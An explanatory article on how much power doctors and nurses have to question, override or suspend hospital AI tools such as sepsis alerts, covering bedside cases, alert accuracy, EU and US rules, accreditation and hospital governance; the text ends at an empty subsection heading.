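# Clinician Authority over AI Recommendations in Hospitals

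## What authority over an AI recommendation means in a hospital

Clinician authority over AI recommendations is the power of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other licensed professionals to reject, question or stop the AI tools that hospitals use in patient care. An AI tool is software whose output comes from a model trained on data. A recommendation is any output meant to influence care, such as an alert, a score, a suggested diagnosis or a drafted order. Hospitals have used such tools for years, many of them inside the electronic health record. Some of the most widespread predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection and a major cause of death in American hospitals. Epic Systems, which sells health record software, released its first sepsis model in 2018 and a second version in 2022. The second version was in 731 hospitals by August 2025, according to company figures cited in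 *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

Hospitals that use AI recommendations commonly say that clinicians remain in charge. How much authority clinicians have depends on what they can do when they think a recommendation is wrong.

*Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report, gives two accounts of how much authority nurses have over sepsis alerts at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse there, was sure an alert for one of her patients was a mistake because she thought the algorithm was ignoring the patient's leukemia. As she understood the rules, she had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, and she could face discipline if she overrode the alert and turned out to be wrong. She drew the blood,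 at some cost to the patient and some risk of infection, and the test came back negative. The medical center's account differs on nearly every point. It says that the protocol is a recommendation, that a nurse who disagrees should use her judgment and contact the physician, and that nobody faces discipline for an override unless it is blatantly against standards of care.

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a dispute over an AI sepsis alert involving Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. The alert flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse, who was directing the work, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and refused, warning that fluid her kidneys could not clear might collect in her lungs. The charge nurse pointed to the alert and repeated the instruction. By Hart's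 account, the patient avoided a dangerous complication because a physician happened to overhear the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI supports its staff's judgment and does not supersede it.

An override is a clinician's decision not to follow a recommendation. Hart made one, but Beebe, who was just as confident in her judgment, did not.

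### What overriding involves, tool by tool

Both nurses were dealing with a risk score, a number that a model computes from the patient's record. Epic's second sepsis model produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and an alert appears when the score crosses a threshold chosen by the hospital. The hospital attaches a protocol to the alert, such as blood tests or fluids. A nurse who overrides the score is therefore declining the protocol, possibly without information that the model used. In an interview, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise argues for these models with the example of a patient whose heart rate goes from 87 to 92 to 107 to 125 over six hours. Only the last reading sets off an alarm. A model can combine that trend with a borderline fever, a line in the nurse's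 own notes and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image reader that looks for bleeding in head CTs. It flags suspect scans, marks the region, attaches a probability and moves the scan up the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist can override it by ignoring the mark or rewriting the report. She has the same image the tool analyzed, so she can check the finding against it, while a nurse given only a risk score has no image to check. The reading order is harder to override because a scan with a missed bleed waits behind the flagged ones, and nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look for it.

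Language models draft visit notes, record summaries and sometimes orders. A clinician overrides a draft by editing it or refusing to sign it. This takes work, because she has to compare the text with what she knows of the patient, and nothing in the text shows what was left out. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* (Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues, 2026) argues that hospitals should treat these products as drafting systems and never as authors of the record, because fluent language can hide errors. Whoever is on shift has to do the checking. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a composite nurse, based on the experiences of real nurses, who spends part of her night looking for mistakes in AI charting summaries and AI-generated orders for a single patient.

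Some systems act without waiting for approval. An automated insulin pump, for example, reads a glucose sensor and changes the dose, though the user can give a manual dose, suspend the pump or switch the automation off. Scientific American describes newer software meant to adjust a patient's oxygen or reorder an emergency room's queue with little human input. Overriding such a system means noticing what it is doing and interrupting it, or undoing the result afterward. This is possible only if the designers built the controls and somebody is watching. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, therefore call for limits on what such systems may do, records that people can audit, and a way to reach a human.

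Clinicians can err by overriding an AI recommendation or by following it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough scrutiny, even when it is wrong. Aviation researchers described it first, according to the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, and experiments have since produced it in radiologists. The bias also occurs when a system gives no alert. A nursing commentary, *Deciding with the machine*, gives the example of a novice who delays reporting a patient's decline because the system flagged nothing. The same commentary describes a ward nurse who, after weeks of false alarms, reflexively dismisses her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she finds stable. Eventually this habit leads to an unwarranted rejection, an override of a correct recommendation.

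Clinicians already override many medication alerts. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a systematic review that found override rates between 46% and 96%. The paper treats each override as valuable information, rather than the usual sign of a bad alert, because an expert who knows the patient has weighed a recommendation and chosen something else. That fairly describes what Hart did, but not the nurse dismissing her third alert by reflex, and counting overrides doesn't distinguish the two cases.

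### Three levels of authority

Hart used case authority, the power to accept, change or reject a recommendation for one patient. His refusal did not change the alert, which would presumably fire again for the next dialysis patient. Preventing that requires tool authority, the power to have a tool investigated, changed, paused or withdrawn. Institutional authority is the power to decide which tools the hospital buys and on what conditions.

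Gaube and colleagues similarly divide oversight into real-time checks on single outputs, systemic review of how a tool performs across many cases, and compliance work that enforces regulations and contracts. In their radiology example, a radiologist corrects the AI's report for one patient. A clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor, and a governance committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups. The radiologist cannot suspend or restrict the tool herself, but she can tell the people who can.

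The alert threshold is one example of what clinicians at the bedside cannot control. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second model, tuned to local data, at four US health systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. Whoever sets the threshold determines how many alerts every nurse in the building will get, and even a nurse with complete case authority has no say in that choice.

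Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which pulls them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser told Scientific American that decisions remain with care teams. Even if that is true, it doesn't address Mitchell's complaint, which is about the stream of alerts rather than any one patient.

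Beebe ran into the same limit with a different device. In 2023 UC Davis Health began using the BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Beebe was also a union representative, and the union's contract let her request a formal discussion with hospital leaders before the rollout. She asked how the device would work on different body types and how fast nurses had to respond to its alerts, and says she got few clear answers. The pilot went ahead. After about a year the hospital dropped the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors. The nurses' doubts had been reasonable, but the hospital decided whether and when to end the pilot.

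Few bedside nurses think they have institutional authority. Goettl worries that companies develop clinical tools without nurses' input and hospitals govern them without nurses, then give them to nurses anyway. In a 2026 survey on a nursing trade site, *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 19% of nurses said they had a real say when their workplace selects and deploys AI tools, 40% said they had no meaningful input and the rest were unsure. Some hospitals involve nurses more. Mount Sinai in New York lets any employee propose a tool, which is much less authority than a vote on what the hospital buys, but a wound-care nurse's idea did become a model that predicts bedsores.

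Clinicians can lack case authority. National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were against patients' interests. Of that group, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor. These percentages carry little weight because they come from about 250 people answering a union's questions, but they suggest that other nurses, like Beebe, believed they needed permission.

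### What a clinician needs in order to use it

A clinician's authority over an AI recommendation helps a patient only if the clinician can exercise it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out what averting a risk requires. An action that would avert the risk must be available, and the overseer must be able to carry it out, know about both the risk and the action, and want to act. On a hospital ward, this means clinicians need information, time, skill, permission and freedom from penalty.

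Policies usually grant clinicians only permission to override an AI recommendation, and even that permission can be useless in practice. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work or a setting where other people disregard the person's actions by default. If a clinician needs a physician's approval to override a recommendation, the right to override is a pseudo-option on a night when no physician calls back.

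Information means knowing enough about the recommendation to judge it. "I can't know why," Beebe said of her sepsis alert. She knew about the leukemia but could not see whether the model had used it, so she could not tell whether she had more information than the model or less. Skill includes the clinical judgment to notice that something is wrong and some knowledge of where a given tool tends to fail. A radiologist who knows that movement during a head CT causes the software to make errors will check a blurred scan more carefully.

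Of the conditions clinicians need to exercise authority over AI recommendations, time is the easiest for a hospital to take away without changing a policy. Gaube and colleagues list time pressure, interruptions and heavy workload as constraints on the radiologist's oversight, and they warn about productivity targets that reward accepting AI output quickly.

Freedom from penalty is the hardest part of this authority to judge from outside. UC Davis says it does not discipline nurses for overrides unless the override is blatantly against standards of care. A manager probably sees that exception as narrow, but it may seem to apply to a nurse who is about to decline a sepsis protocol, since the protocol exists because prompt treatment saves lives. Gaube and colleagues consider whether an overseer is willing to act and how intervening might damage their reputation. Reluctance or concern for reputation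 can stop a clinician who has the formal right to say no.

These conditions separate two kinds of oversight. In substantive oversight, named people have the information, time, skill and power to change what happens, and records show that they use that power. Declaratory oversight is asserted in a policy or an ethics statement without the powers, resources or records that would make it work. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The statements from UC Davis, Kaiser and Hart's hospital all place judgment with the staff, in much the same words. A hospital with either kind of oversight could have issued any of them, so finding out which kind a hospital has requires an audit of its records.

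### A hospital with 1,000 admissions a month

A hypothetical hospital can illustrate how often a clinician should expect a sepsis alert to be wrong. The hospital admits 1,000 patients a month, of whom 50 have sepsis. Its alert flags 80% of the patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of the patients who don't (its specificity).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
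| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which here is 40 out of 135, or about 30%. Most alerts are false because sepsis is rare. The tool wrongly flags only a tenth of patients without sepsis, but there are 950 of them, so it gives 95 false alerts. It correctly flags four-fifths of the 50 patients who have sepsis, which gives 40 true alerts. If 20 patients in 1,000 had sepsis, the same tool would give 16 true alerts and 98 false ones, and the positive predictive value would fall to 14%.

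Real tools do worse than this invented one. Across the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 2.2% and 7.1% of patients had sepsis, and at 60% sensitivity the positive predictive value ranged from 13% to 26%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a value of 14.5% for an untuned version of the same model at three hospitals near Boston, or about six false alerts for each true one. That figure counts each hospital stay once. Judged hour by hour, which is closer to what staff experience, the model's predictions had a value of 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

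So a nurse who doubts an alert is probably right, even before she looks at the patient. But if staff at the example hospital dismissed all 135 alerts, they would be right 95 times and wrong about 40 people with sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site, before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or tests for sepsis, so a wrong dismissal can delay a patient's care by hours. If staff followed every alert, 95 patients a month would undergo tests or treatment for a condition they do not have. Most would come to little harm, but a dialysis patient might be harmed by being given fluids.

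The remaining 10 patients have sepsis but set off no alert. A clinician has no recommendation to override for these patients, and she will recognize their sepsis only if she does not take the lack of an alert as reassurance.

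## What laws and accreditors require of hospitals

Most rules on AI tools in hospitals put duties on the companies that make them or the hospitals that use them. Very few give nurses or doctors a power they could assert against their employer. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. It requires that the people overseeing certain systems be able to disregard or stop them, but for most medical tools this requirement does not apply until August 2028. In the United States, federal rules deal mainly with the software and what its makers disclose. A few states require a licensed professional to review AI output, and hospitals can choose to seek certification from a private organization.

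### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's 2024 AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and sets the heaviest duties for those it classes as high-risk. It divides the duties between the provider, normally the vendor, and the deployer, the organization that uses the system, such as a hospital that buys a sepsis model. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most clinical AI tools to count as high-risk, including diagnostic tools, decision support and triage algorithms.

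Article 14 deals with human oversight. In the amended text published as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the vendor must supply the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it, "as appropriate and proportionate," to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
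- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

The power to disregard or reverse an output matches the definition of case authority almost word for word, but Article 14 regulates how vendors build software. A sepsis alert that any nurse can dismiss with a click would satisfy this part of the article, even if the hospital's protocol requires her to get a physician's approval first. Melissa Beebe understood the rules at UC Davis to require that approval, so making the alert easier to dismiss would not have helped her.

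Article 26 requires a hospital to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support." The word "authority" is the closest the Act comes to requiring hospitals to let staff reject an AI recommendation. The article does not specify how much authority they need, and it leaves hospitals free to organize their own resources and activities when they carry out the vendor's oversight measures.

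Nurses' authority to override the sepsis alert therefore depends largely on whom the hospital names as its overseers. If the hospital names the ward nurses, it will have trouble defending a rule that they need permission to override. If it names one physician in the informatics department, the nurses gain very little, because Article 14 is written for the people the hospital assigns to oversight. Article 26 doesn't plainly forbid naming only that physician, but it is hard to see how one physician in an office could oversee alerts on every ward at night.

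Hospitals must also monitor their high-risk systems. If a hospital has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor or distributor and the national authority without undue delay. "Risk" here means, as in EU product safety law, potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. A sepsis model that had stopped flagging dialysis patients would probably present such a risk, but routine false alarms probably would not.

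Article 26 places the duty to suspend a tool on the hospital and does not let a nurse suspend it herself. She can report what she has seen, which may give the hospital the "reason" that triggers its duty. A written report on file would make it harder for the hospital to claim that it had no reason to act. Hospitals must also report serious incidents immediately and keep any automatic system logs they control for at least six months. Breaches of the high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Dennstädt and colleagues.

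Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before putting a high-risk system into use at the workplace. The Act limits this to workers who will be "subject to the use" of the system, which may or may not include a nurse who receives alerts about her patients. Even if it does include her, she gets only notice, whereas Beebe's union contract already gave Beebe a formal discussion with hospital leaders.

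Dennstädt and colleagues also list a fundamental rights impact assessment among hospitals' mandatory duties. In this assessment, the deployer describes who might be harmed, how human oversight will work and how people can complain. Article 27 requires the assessment for fewer systems than they suggest. It covers systems that are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage, but not those that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. A public hospital would need it for an emergency triage system but not for software that detects bleeding on a head CT.

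### When the EU duties start

Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to any hospital. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for medical devices. In July 2026, the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for medical devices, citing late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Guidance written before July, including the June paper by Dennstädt and colleagues, still gives August 2026. Most of the standards remain unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published so far, on quality management.

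The later date applies to medical software that an outside body must approve before sale. The high-risk rules generally don't apply to software in the lowest device class, which manufacturers certify themselves.

Older tools may also be exempt, because the high-risk duties apply to a tool marketed before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. A private hospital could buy an image reader in early 2028 and use it for years with no duties under Article 26, as long as the vendor made no significant design changes. Vendors rarely leave a design unchanged for long, and a replacement on the scale of Epic's second sepsis model would probably count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of August 2, 2030, which binds both vendors and users, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This deadline covers public hospitals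 to the extent that they count as public authorities.

The duties could also be reduced before they take effect. The July law lets the European Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. A separate proposal to simplify the EU's device regulations would go much further, taking medical devices out of the high-risk requirements unless a later act put specific ones back, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported on November 25 that the European Parliament would vote on the simplification in December.

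The device industry has wanted something like this for some time. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade group MedTech Europe complains that the July law exempted industrial AI but not medical devices, and argues for a single route to compliance through device law. Its case is reasonable for manufacturers, since two sets of rules on testing and documentation for one product are bound to overlap. The case is weaker for hospitals, because device law mostly regulates manufacturers and has no close counterpart to the requirement that a hospital's overseers have authority and support. If the proposal passes as drafted, that requirement would disappear for most clinical tools before it applied.

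One relevant duty, AI literacy under Article 4, has bound hospitals since February 2025. It originally required organizations to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough, but since July 2026 they need only take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Dennstädt and colleagues think hospitals should start training anyway, because clinicians cannot override a system without knowing how it tends to fail. They cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

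### Federal rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted certain decision support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyze a medical image or a signal from a device or lab instrument.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
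- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on it.

The FDA reissued its guidance on these four conditions in January 2026. Unlike the statute, the guidance is not legally binding. Software that checks a head CT for bleeding fails the first condition, so it is a device. A drug interaction alert that names the drugs and cites its source can meet all four. Sepsis scores are harder to classify. The FDA doubts that clinicians making urgent decisions have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so urgency counts against the exemption. The January version is more lenient in one respect. When only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements just because the software gives only that one.

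Under the independent-review test, software avoids FDA device regulation if a professional could check its recommendations. The test does not require hospitals to give clinicians time to do so. A tool could pass because a physician at a desk can follow its explanations, then be used by a nurse with six patients who may not have time to read them.

In their JAMA commentary *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen attribute part of the gap in federal oversight to the FDA's decision to focus on automated tools with no physician in the loop. Covering every medical AI tool would require a much larger FDA budget and heavy spending by industry, though they think it might save money overall because hospitals would no longer repeat each other's checks. The FDA has not settled its approach to generative AI. On October 19, 2026, the American Hospital Association sent the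 agency recommendations on possible frameworks (AHA News, *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices*, 2026).

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies directly to hospitals. It bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, which covers nearly every hospital. Since May 2025, a 2024 regulation under this law has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their patient care decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule covers paper flowcharts as well as AI. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulation's gender identity provisions but not its requirements for decision tools. The rule gives clinicians no power, but if one notices that a tool's scores run low for a particular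 group, the hospital must look into it.

Since January 2025, the federal health IT rule has required companies that sell certified health record software to give users access to 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive model they supply. These include the model's intended use, uses the developer warns against, who was in the training data and how the model performed in testing. A nurse in Beebe's position could in principle learn whether the developer had left cancer patients out of the training data. But the attributes describe the model in general, so she would not learn why it flagged her patient that night.

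In December 2025 the health department proposed removing this requirement as part of a broader cut to certification rules. A hospital that relies on the attributes should therefore check the current rule and require the same disclosures in its contracts.

### State laws

States license doctors and nurses, so their laws can bind individual clinicians. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in effect since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they stay within their license, tell patients about the AI, and review the records it creates according to Texas Medical Board standards. The law makes practitioners responsible for this review but does not require their employers to give them time for it.

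In August 2025, Illinois passed a stricter law for psychotherapy, the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. It bars AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan that AI generates. The law would apply to therapy in a hospital but not to a sepsis alert.

California has two relevant laws, both in effect since January 2025. Senate Bill 1120 requires a licensed physician or other qualified professional to decide whether care is medically necessary when an insurer uses AI to review claims. It applies to health insurers, so it protects a doctor's treatment plan from an insurer's algorithm but does not cover the hospital's own tools. Assembly Bill 3030 requires hospitals to put a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed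 the message first.

None of these four laws prohibits employers from disciplining a clinician who rejects an AI recommendation. She could argue that a legal duty to review AI output makes little sense if she may only agree with it. That argument is much weaker than an explicit legal protection, so a nurse facing discipline would probably have to rely on whistleblower law or her union contract.

Some bills have gone further than these statutes. Georgia's House Bill 887, introduced in 2024 but not passed, would have required someone with the authority to override the AI to meaningfully review any healthcare decision it produced. Clinicians would still have needed another law to protect them from retaliation for using that authority.

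### Accreditation and certification

Private bodies have filled some of the gaps in federal law. The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of American hospitals, which must meet its accreditation requirements before they can bill insurers. In September 2025 it published nonbinding guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes industry. According to *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, the guidance covers seven areas: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training.

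It calls for hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and checked it for bias, test the tool on local data, and keep monitoring it after launch. Monitoring should be closest for tools that most directly affect decisions about patients. Hospitals should also report AI activities and adverse events to their governing boards.

The seven areas include less for clinicians, and none covers a clinician's power to reject an AI recommendation. The governance structure should include people from the relevant clinical areas, "as appropriate." Hospitals should train staff for their roles and add AI incidents to their existing safety reporting systems, and they can share reports confidentially with an independent organization.

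Small hospitals may struggle even with this much. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, Palmieri and colleagues note. They cite research in which 61% of hospitals using AI had tested its accuracy locally and 44% had checked it for bias on their own data. They also question whether thousands of hospitals should each do this work. Hospitals don't have to assess every new doctor's competence from scratch because they can rely on state licensing agencies, but no such agency exists for AI tools. CHAI proposed a network of private laboratories to vet algorithms for everyone. The Trump administration opposes the idea, and there is concern that an industry-heavy coalition could entrench the dominant vendors and become an unofficial regulator.

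The guidance could gain legal weight without becoming mandatory, because courts sometimes use reputable organizations' recommendations when deciding what reasonable care requires.

In June 2026 the Joint Commission turned the subject into a voluntary certification, the Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare program. Hospitals, small rural "critical access" hospitals and whole health systems can apply. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, an applicant must demonstrate that it has the governance, safeguards, monitoring and education to use AI responsibly. The standards cover five areas:

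- governance;
- data management;
- reduction of risk and bias;
- monitoring, evaluation and validation of safety, performance and responsible use;
- transparency, education and training.

An assessor therefore examines the hospital. For the hypothetical hospital's sepsis alert, she would presumably ask who approved it, how the hospital manages the data behind it, how staff checked it for bias, who tracks its performance and what training the nurses received. She would not rule on whether 95 false alerts a month are too many. The program does not certify individual AI tools, so a vendor cannot cite a customer's certificate as proof that its product works. Whether certified hospitals oversee their tools well is a separate question.

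CHAI published governance playbooks the week before the certification launched. They cover AI policy, organizational structure, resources, management of a tool over its life, risk and impact assessment, data, outside vendors, and education and feedback. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) describes them as a practical framework for hospitals that want the certificate. More than 100 healthcare organizations contributed. Each hospital is supposed to adapt the playbooks to its own circumstances, which suits small hospitals but also means that two hospitals can follow the same playbook and give their nurses quite different powers.

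In August 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system, became the first to earn the certification (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). Its medical informatics chief said it had been refining its AI governance for years, so its success is weak evidence of how a hospital starting without AI governance would fare. The Joint Commission's leaders say they designed the program for small rural clinics as well as major systems (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*).

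The American College of Radiology has launched an accreditation program that evaluates how imaging facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI, Jeffries (2026) reported on December 2 in *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*. The program will start with 10 pilot sites in 2027.

### England's clinical safety officer

England instead applies health software rules that are older than the current wave of AI. The DCB0129 standard binds manufacturers, and its companion, DCB0160, binds the health organizations that deploy the software. Both have a legal basis in the Health and Social Care Act 2012. NHS England has had them under review, so a hospital may need to check for newer versions.

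Under DCB0160, a hospital must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The officer's team lists the ways the software could harm a patient, rates the severity and likelihood of each, and records them in a hazard log along with the measures taken to reduce them. For a sepsis alert, one hazard would be that a nurse assumes a patient is fine because no alert has appeared. Training might reduce that risk, as might an on-screen note that the model misses cases. The officer then signs off a safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The hospital must revisit the safety case when the software changes.

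The American rules give no one this kind of power. A named clinician takes part in the decision before a tool reaches patients, and if she refuses to sign, the managers above her must address her objection in writing. Only she holds this power, so a ward nurse gains no new right to override the tool, although the nurse does know which clinician to call about a dangerous alert. The officer also works for the hospital whose software she judges, so her independence depends a good deal on her seniority and how much time she has for the role.

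### The rules by what they give clinicians

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | Status in December 2026 | What clinicians get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0160 (England) | Health organizations using the software | Hazard log, safety case, clinical safety officer | In force, under review | A power for one named clinician |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Vendors | Systems that overseers can disregard or stop | Applies from December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (devices) | The technical means to override, for assigned overseers |
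| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospitals | Overseers with authority; monitoring; suspension of risky systems | Same dates as Article 14 | Authority for assigned overseers; otherwise a hospital duty |
| Federal health IT rule | Makers of certified record software | 31 facts about each predictive model they supply | Applied from January 2025; removal proposed December 2025 | Information |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Vendors and hospitals | Measures to support AI literacy | In force, softened July 2026 | Training |
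| FDA decision support test | Software makers | A reviewable basis for recommendations, as a condition of exemption | Statute in force; guidance reissued January 2026 | No power over the hospital |
| Section 1557 rule | Hospitals with federal funding | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by decision tools | Applied from May 2025 | Hospital duty only |
| California AB 3030 | Hospitals, clinics and practices | Disclaimer on AI-written clinical messages unless a professional reviews them | In effect since January 2025 | Hospital duty only |
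| California SB 1120 | Health insurers | A licensed professional decides medical necessity | In effect since January 2025 | Nothing against hospital tools |
| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners | Review of AI-created records; disclosure to patients | In effect since September 2025 | A duty of their own |
| Illinois therapy law | Therapy professionals and services | Professional approval of AI treatment plans | In effect since August 2025 | A duty to review, with power to withhold approval |
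| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Nobody | Governance, local testing, monitoring, reporting, training | Voluntary | Possible committee seat and reporting route |
| Joint Commission certification | Hospitals that apply | Evidence of governance, monitoring and training | Voluntary, open since June 2026 | No stated power to override |
| American College of Radiology accreditation | Imaging facilities that apply | Governance, deployment and monitoring of AI | Launched; 10 pilot sites in 2027 | Nothing yet |

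## Giving committees, tool owners and clinicians defined powers

Because the law leaves so much to hospitals, what a nurse or doctor may do about an AI tool depends mostly on the hospital's policies, committee charters and union contracts. To give clinicians real authority, these documents need decision rights, which are written rules naming who may make a particular decision. A statement that clinicians are in charge doesn't specify which clinicians may make which decisions.

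In 2025, managers and unions at Kaiser Permanente found it hard to turn that principle into a rule. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, describe more than 150 hours of talks on AI between Kaiser and an alliance of unions that represents about 62,000 of its workers. Both sides wanted to protect human judgment, but they argued over the word "override." Managers said the law already makes licensed professionals responsible for decisions, and they considered that enough protection. The unions also represent unlicensed staff and wanted their decisions protected too. The two sides eventually agreed on a preamble saying that AI shall "complement clinical judgment and professional practice." The preamble sets no enforceable limits, and that wording does not establish whether a nurse may decline a sepsis protocol.

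### From a list of tools to a route for complaints

A hospital can't assign powers over tools it doesn't know it has, so it needs an inventory first. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends a searchable list of every clinical AI tool in use, with each tool's purpose, intended users, conditions for use and the person accountable for it. The white paper, from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, draws on a workshop and conversations with health systems, developers and regulators.

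Compiling the list can be difficult. Kaiser's unions repeatedly asked for one, and managers answered each time that it might not be feasible, partly because Kaiser's regions and units buy their own technology. Tools that come with the health record system are also easy to miss because the hospital may not have bought them separately. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 80% of American hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 got some of it from their health record vendor.

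The hospital then gives each tool a risk tier. Parkview Health in Fort Wayne, Indiana, uses high, medium and low, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?*. Tools that influence diagnosis or treatment go through rigorous validation, and scheduling assistants get a lighter review. But even a low-risk tool needs someone who can intervene. The composite nurse in Wells and Park spends a week looking for anyone on staff who can override the AI system that assigns shifts, which a hospital might reasonably put in its lowest tier.

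The tool owner is the named person accountable for one AI tool while it is in use. Duke Health divides the work between a clinical owner, who knows the care that the tool affects, and a model owner, who knows the software. Joyce and colleagues want an internal technical owner even for a vendor's product, and some hospitals appoint someone from the IT department. If the two owners disagree, one must have the final say. For a sepsis alert, it makes sense to treat the clinical owner as the tool owner, because most disputes will be about care.

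The person named as a tool's owner should not take the blame for everything that goes wrong. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes dividing accountability according to what each party controls. Physicians would answer for their judgment in individual cases, hospitals for local testing, workflow and monitoring, and developers for the model's design.

A hospital's governance committee approves AI tools and oversees their use. Its charter should list the tools that need its approval, its voting members, the departments that must follow its decisions and the decisions it leaves to tool owners. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance*, which gathers advice from 10 healthcare organizations, says the committee should also define which software counts as "governable AI" and set explicit thresholds for approving or rejecting a tool.

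Finally, clinicians need an escalation route, a sequence of people to go to when a tool seems wrong. On a ward it might run from the charge nurse to the clinical owner, the committee chair and the chief medical officer, with a deadline at each stage and someone on call at night. Clinicians should also be able to skip a stage, because the person at that stage may be the one telling them to follow the tool, as the charge nurse did when Adam Hart refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient in Nevada.

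### Who runs a tool and who reviews it

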